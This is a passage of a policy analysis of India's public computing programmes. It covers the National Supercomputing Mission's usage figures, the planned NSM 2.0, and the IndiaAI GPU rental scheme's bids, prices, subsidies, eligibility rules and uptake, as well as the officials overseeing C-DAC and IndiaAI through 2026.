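Demand for the machines is high. PIB reported in August 2025 that most ran at over 85% of capacity and many at over 95%. The IIT Madras system passed 80% within eight months of opening. These percentages don't measure how long researchers wait or how efficiently their programs run. A node normally counts as busy while a job occupies it, even if a badly written program uses only a tenth of the node's speed.

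The Department of Science and Technology reports more than 14,000 users from over 260 institutes and 12.9 million completed jobs. This averages about 900 jobs per user, but a job can be a test lasting a few seconds or a simulation lasting several weeks. Hours of computing time by field and institution would be more informative because they would show, for instance, whether scientists at small colleges get a substantial share of that time or mainly hold accounts.

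Some of the official numbers are also out of date. In both November 2024 and August 2025, ministers reported totals of over 10,000 researchers, 1,700 doctoral students, 200 institutions and 10 million computing jobs, although four machines had been added in between. The reported number of research papers rose from 1,200 in November 2024 to 1,500 the following February, in a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house, and was still 1,500 in August. Research output is unlikely to have grown by a quarter in three months and then stopped for six, so officials evidently update the figure only occasionally.

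The best-known scientific result linked to the mission is materials research that won the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing, for a team that included IISc scientists. The minister told the Lok Sabha in 2024 that IISc researchers had won it for work on the mission's PARAM Pravega, but the team ran its record calculation on Frontier, an American exascale computer, at about 660 PF. This is 200 times PARAM Pravega's peak, so the Indian machine can only have helped with smaller runs.

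The number of people trained rose from 22,000 in early 2025 to 27,500 in the department's latest count. This total includes people who attended workshops, hackathons, boot camps and courses for college teachers. C-DAC also offers women and students from historically disadvantaged castes and tribes a free six-month diploma in running supercomputers and writing software for them. The total does not separate diploma graduates, who may be able to run a machine like PARAM Rudra, from people who attended a hackathon, who probably can't.

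### NSM 2.0

The successor programme, NSM 2.0, aims for exascale computing. Its draft proposal calls for machines of 100, 200 and 500 petaflops from 2027 and a total of 2 exaflops by about 2030, according to India Strategic. That total is 29 times the mission's capacity in September 2026. The proposal would combine conventional supercomputers with AI and quantum hardware, and C-DAC wants to use more Indian components, including processors.

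The target of two exaflops is a combined total, whereas an exascale computer reaches one exaflop by itself. The three machines in the draft add up to 800 PF, and the largest would reach half an exaflop. The published target does not specify whether it is measured in double precision or AI petaflops. Two exaflops in double precision would be a huge advance for India, but AIRAWAT's 2020-era chips already provide a fifth of that figure in AI petaflops.

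The programme had not yet begun in December 2025, although several outlets reported that it had. Indian Masterminds' *India Launches National Supercomputing Mission 2.0* described an official launch at Supercomputing India 2025, a conference in Bengaluru. C-DAC presented a plan there and signed agreements with research institutions. Days before the conference, the science minister had told parliament that the roadmap was still "being developed", and India Strategic noted that the money depended on cabinet approval.

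The cabinet does not appear to have approved NSM 2.0 by December 2026, and the government has said only that it expects the budget to exceed the first mission's Rs 4,500 crore. A 100 PF machine in 2027 therefore looks unlikely, especially since C-DAC took about five years to get from the third-phase plan to a 20 PF machine even with the money already approved.

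## The IndiaAI compute programme and the officials in charge, 2024 to December 2026

The government has been paying private companies for AI computing while NSM 2.0 awaits cabinet approval. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore. The largest item is access to GPUs, at Rs 4,563.36 crore or 44% of the total, according to Organiser's *Government accelerates IndiaAI GPU access portal as DeepSeek challenges AI compute norms* (2025). That is slightly more than the National Supercomputing Mission's entire budget.

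The original target was 10,000 GPUs. Companies own the GPUs and run them in their own data centres, and the government did not plan to buy them. IndiaAI, the office in charge, settles the prices, approves the users and pays part of the cost.

### Bids, prices and the subsidy

IndiaAI is a unit within Digital India Corporation, another body under MeitY. It invited bids on 16 August 2024, and 19 firms had responded when bidding closed on 28 November, according to MeitY's reply to parliament, *IndiaAI Mission* (2024). Digital India Corporation's *MeitY accelerates empanelment of agencies to provide AI compute and services* explains that a technical committee judged the proposals and that IndiaAI would open price bids only from firms that passed.

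Ten firms offered a total of 18,693 GPUs, of which 14,461 were already running in their data centres, according to MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025). The firms included Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, the owner of the supercomputer that overtook AIRAWAT. Their contracts last 36 months and may be extended by 12.

For each type of chip, the lowest bid sets the rate. In March 2025 the average rate was Rs 115 an hour per GPU, and the providers had offered 14,517 GPUs at the lowest-bid rates, according to a reply to the Rajya Sabha (2025). The method produces some odd prices, such as those in the second round's list, where one NVIDIA H200 costs Rs 140 an hour, two cost Rs 680 and eight cost Rs 1,125.

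The government pays up to 40% of computing costs for most users. It pays the full cost for companies building foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, as Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reported. These companies also get 25% of that sum for data and staff, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). In return for subsidised computing, the state is to take a 1–2% stake in the start-up Sarvam, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*.

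Officials usually advertise Rs 65 per GPU-hour, which seems to be an average across all chips after the 40% subsidy. Users of the better chips pay more. The second-round prices in the table come from PIB's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). C-DAC's AIRAWAT rates for start-ups, universities and public bodies come from Nasscom's *Accessing AIRAWAT-PSAI System*.

| GPU | On demand, Rs per hour | One-month booking, Rs per hour | On demand after 40% subsidy |
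|---|---|---|---|
| AIRAWAT, A100 with 40 GB | 160 | 96 | Not in the scheme |
| IndiaAI, A100 with 80 GB | 136 | 89 | 82 |
| IndiaAI, H100 (SXM version) | 153 | 134 | 92 |
| IndiaAI, B200 | 323 | 308 | 194 |
| IndiaAI, Intel Gaudi 2 | 58 | 47 | 35 |

C-DAC's on-demand list price is therefore higher than the unsubsidised private price for an A100 with twice the memory. With the subsidy, an eligible user can rent the newer H100 for little more than half of what C-DAC charges for an A100. C-DAC gives start-ups some free credits first and waives support charges, but Rs 160 an hour is not the "nominal cost" that a MeitY official asked for in 2023.

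### Who may apply and how IndiaAI allots time

Under IndiaAI's rules, researchers qualify if they have an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in a sufficiently prominent AI journal. Start-ups need official recognition, experience in AI, and either Rs 50 lakh (Rs 5 million) in annual revenue or Rs 1 crore (Rs 10 million) in funding. Students can also apply, for example if they hold an IndiaAI fellowship. The rules exclude most people who only want to experiment, and probably some very new companies.

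Applicants submit a project proposal and an itemised cost estimate. According to the portal's IndiaAI guidance, requests below 5,000 GPU-hours are approved automatically. That is enough to run eight GPUs for 26 days, which suits adapting an existing model. Training a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on AIRAWAT would take nearly 190,000 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, so a project of that size has to go to a monitoring and evaluation committee. The committee takes requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next. If it keeps to that timetable, applicants wait two to six weeks. Approved applicants have 30 days to start, and they pay the provider whatever the subsidy doesn't cover.

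*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), by the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru policy institute, blamed such procedures for low use. It counted just over 300 users in February 2026, with 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. A wait of a few weeks hurts a start-up, but it seems unlikely to explain so many unused GPUs by itself. Most users still have to pay 60% of the price, and some of the listed GPUs may not have been ready.

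### 45,000 GPUs and AIRAWAT's 656

The official total rose from 34,333 GPUs in May 2025 to 38,231 in March 2026. Several reports from June 2026 gave "more than 38,000", but PIB later put that month's total at over 45,000. *MeitY adds 24,000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, a trade report, gives 62,000, which probably includes GPUs that companies had promised but not yet supplied.

MeitY confirmed to parliament in February 2025 that AIRAWAT had 656 GPUs. IndiaAI's total is about 69 times that number. The NSM was commissioning another 1,132 GPUs at the time, including 640 in Bengaluru and 400 at IIT Delhi. With these added to AIRAWAT's, the public machines have only 4% as many GPUs as IndiaAI.

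The comparison overstates IndiaAI's capacity, because IndiaAI's total includes small chips and GPUs that providers had only agreed to supply. Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission* reported that providers had installed about 17,000 by mid-2025, roughly half of the official total at the time. Jio and CtrlS had not yet deployed any of theirs. IndiaAI's GPUs are also spread across many companies' data centres, so no single user can train a model on all of them together.

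Actual use is harder to establish. By August 2026 IndiaAI had approved 237 projects and 93.18 lakh GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). AIRAWAT could supply that many hours in about 19 months, though on slower chips. But IndiaAI's total almost certainly leaves out the companies building foundation models. One of them, Gnani.ai, received 1.3 crore GPU-hours under a Rs 177 crore order, according to siliconindia's *E2E Networks Bags Rs 177 Crore GPU Allocation Order*. That is more than the 237 projects combined, and AIRAWAT would need over two years to supply it.

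The subsidies are further evidence of this. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* page gives a total subsidy allocation of about Rs 1,326 crore. Spread over 93.18 lakh hours, this would be more than Rs 1,400 an hour, over nine times the full hourly price of an H100. So most of the money has probably gone to a small number of model builders.

### C-DAC's part in the scheme

C-DAC appears to have no formal role in IndiaAI's compute scheme. The evidence is thin and consists mostly of documents that describe the scheme without mentioning C-DAC. MeitY's 2024 reply names the IndiaAI division as the implementing body, and the seven second-round bidders are all private companies. It is unclear whether any C-DAC engineers sit on the committee that evaluates bids.

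MeitY's statement of February 2025 is more direct evidence, because it lists AIRAWAT separately from the IndiaAI Mission. AIRAWAT also has its own application form and prices. *C-DAC Key to India's Space and Digital Future* (2026) reports that MeitY's Secretary, S. Krishnan, spoke at C-DAC's foundation day in March 2026 and praised C-DAC's contributions to the national missions for supercomputing, semiconductors and quantum technology. The account of his speech does not mention IndiaAI.

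The government has also ordered its own AI machine, but is putting it at the National Informatics Centre (NIC) in Delhi, which runs the government's computer systems. The ministry told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 that it had issued a purchase order for a system of about 1.1 exaflops. This is almost certainly a figure for AI performance, in which case the machine will have about 2.7 times AIRAWAT's rated speed. NIC had previously run much smaller AI machines in Delhi and Kolkata. In 2025 Abhishek Singh headed both NIC and IndiaAI, which may have made NIC a convenient host.

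C-DAC's larger contribution could be an Indian GPU. In June 2025, Das reported in *India Eyes 2030 Date for Top-End GPU Line* that C-DAC's Bengaluru engineers had $200 million to develop one by 2030. Krishnan has since announced that India will have its own GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026), though he may have meant a different chip. A first design by late 2028 is possible, but one that competes with NVIDIA's is very unlikely, given that C-DAC's newest processor in December 2025 had two cores.

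### Renting from companies or running public machines

MeitY's leaders have argued for renting compute. Krishnan said early on that the government would pay up to half the cost of computing infrastructure built with private firms, according to *Government to fund up to 50 per cent of AI compute infrastructure*. Indian Masterminds (2025) quotes the official argument that such partnerships are "both innovative and frugal".

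The best evidence for the rental scheme is its speed. IndiaAI had about 17,000 working GPUs within a year of inviting bids, while AIRAWAT's planned expansion seems never to have happened. Companies can also offer newer chips in each round, whereas AIRAWAT still has its A100s.

Takshashila proposes a more market-based scheme, in which start-ups could spend vouchers on any cloud service that meets open standards if they publish the resulting models and data. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, objects to the subsidy itself. He argues that computing gets cheaper without public help, while only the state will collect data in India's many languages. That is a good argument for spending more on data, but a start-up that wants to train a model now can't wait for prices to fall.

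Supporters of public machines, such as NITI Aayog and Magesh, worry about control of data and systems. A C-DAC official told Outlook Business that a US order on chip exports had been "a wake-up call" (*India Fast-Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch*). But export limits would affect C-DAC as much as Yotta, since both buy from NVIDIA. The official's point is a stronger argument for designing Indian chips than for public ownership of American ones.

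IndiaAI's latest bidding round weakens the financial case for renting. In October 2026 a senior official admitted that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The ministry therefore plans to let providers sell to customers abroad. It will buy five years of time on the next 10,000 GPUs in advance and pass it on to users as they apply.

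Under this plan the government would pay for idle GPUs, much as it would if it owned them, but the companies would keep the hardware at the end. At the earlier average of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, 10,000 GPUs would cost about Rs 5,000 crore over five years, more than the scheme's original budget. Payments from users and discounts for long bookings should reduce the final bill.

### Who oversees what

Krishnan is the most senior civil servant over both C-DAC and IndiaAI. Alkesh Sharma held that post in May 2023, when AIRAWAT entered the TOP500. The table gives the latest date for which a source shows each person in office.

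| Post | Holder | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Minister for Electronics and IT | Ashwini Vaishnaw | February 2026 |
| Minister of State, MeitY | Jitin Prasada | August 2026 |
| Secretary, MeitY | S. Krishnan | November 2026 |
| Additional Secretary, MeitY | Amitesh Kumar Sinha | July 2026 |
| Joint Secretary, MeitY, and chief operating officer, IndiaAI | Sudeep Shrivastava | August 2026 (Joint Secretary), June 2026 (IndiaAI) |
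| Group Coordinator (R&D in IT), MeitY | Manoj Jain | August 2026 |
| Chief executive, IndiaAI | Saurabh Vijay | June 2026 |
| Director General, NIC | Priyank Bharti | June 2026 |
| Secretary, DST | Umesh Waghmare | July 2026 |
| Director General, C-DAC | E. Magesh | October 2026 |

Only Krishnan and Magesh have confirmation from the autumn, so some of the others could have moved by December 2026.

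The cabinet approves each mission and its budget. MeitY then controls the money for IndiaAI and AIRAWAT, but shares control of the NSM's money with DST, which got a new head in 2026. Rediff's *Veteran Physicist Umesh Waghmare To Lead Science And Technology Department* (2026) reported on 1 July that Waghmare would succeed Abhay Karandikar. By late July Karandikar was a member of NITI Aayog, according to the programme for the mission's *NSM Conclave 2026*, a conference in Pune.

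The NSM gets its technical direction from its advisory committee and, day to day, from a Mission Directorate. The conference programme lists B. S. Jagadeesh and Rajendra Joshi in the Directorate but does not name its head. The Directorate used a C-DAC email address to organise the conference, so it evidently works closely with C-DAC. Pratishtha Pandey of DST and Sunita Verma of MeitY chaired sessions on Indian-made components.

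In 2023 Verma was the ministry's group coordinator for research in electronics, IT and AI. Jain now has the IT research title, so he has probably taken over at least part of her portfolio. C-DAC and IISc carry out the NSM's work, while IndiaAI relies on its private providers.

Shrivastava is the clearest link between the two programmes. He became IndiaAI's chief operating officer in June 2026, a post Kavita Bhatia had held earlier. As Joint Secretary, he also spoke at C-DAC's foundation day, chaired a session at the NSM conference and attended C-DAC's signing of an agreement with the Geological Survey of India in August, according to ANI's *C-DAC, GSI Sign MoU to Boost Mineral Exploration and Disaster Management* (2026). If the government wanted to bring AIRAWAT into IndiaAI's scheme, the proposal would probably go to him.

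### The vacancy of April and May 2026

Business Today (2026) reported that an order of 31 March 2026 moved Singh to the National Testing Agency, which runs national examinations, without naming a successor. IndiaAI had no chief executive for about two months. IndianMandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026) reported Vijay's appointment on 2 June, and IndiaAI announced his arrival three days later. He is a part-time chief executive because he still runs the Unique Identification Authority of India, the national identity agency.

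The gap may have slowed approvals. IndiaAI had approved 190 projects by 25 March 2026, about a year after the portal opened, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). IndiaAI approved only 47 more by 6 August, so the monthly average fell from about 15 to about 11. Weak demand could explain the slowdown just as well. The number of foundation-model proposals IndiaAI supports rose from 12 in early June to 20 in August, which would fit a backlog clearing once Vijay arrived.

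New GPUs were also late, but that delay began before Singh left. On 17 February, Vaishnaw promised that 20,000 more would arrive "in the coming weeks" (PIB, *India's AI Moment*, 2026). By June, IndiaAI had added about 7,000. Singh's departure probably had little effect on C-DAC's own work, since Magesh and Krishnan kept their posts and AIRAWAT did not depend on IndiaAI's chief executive.
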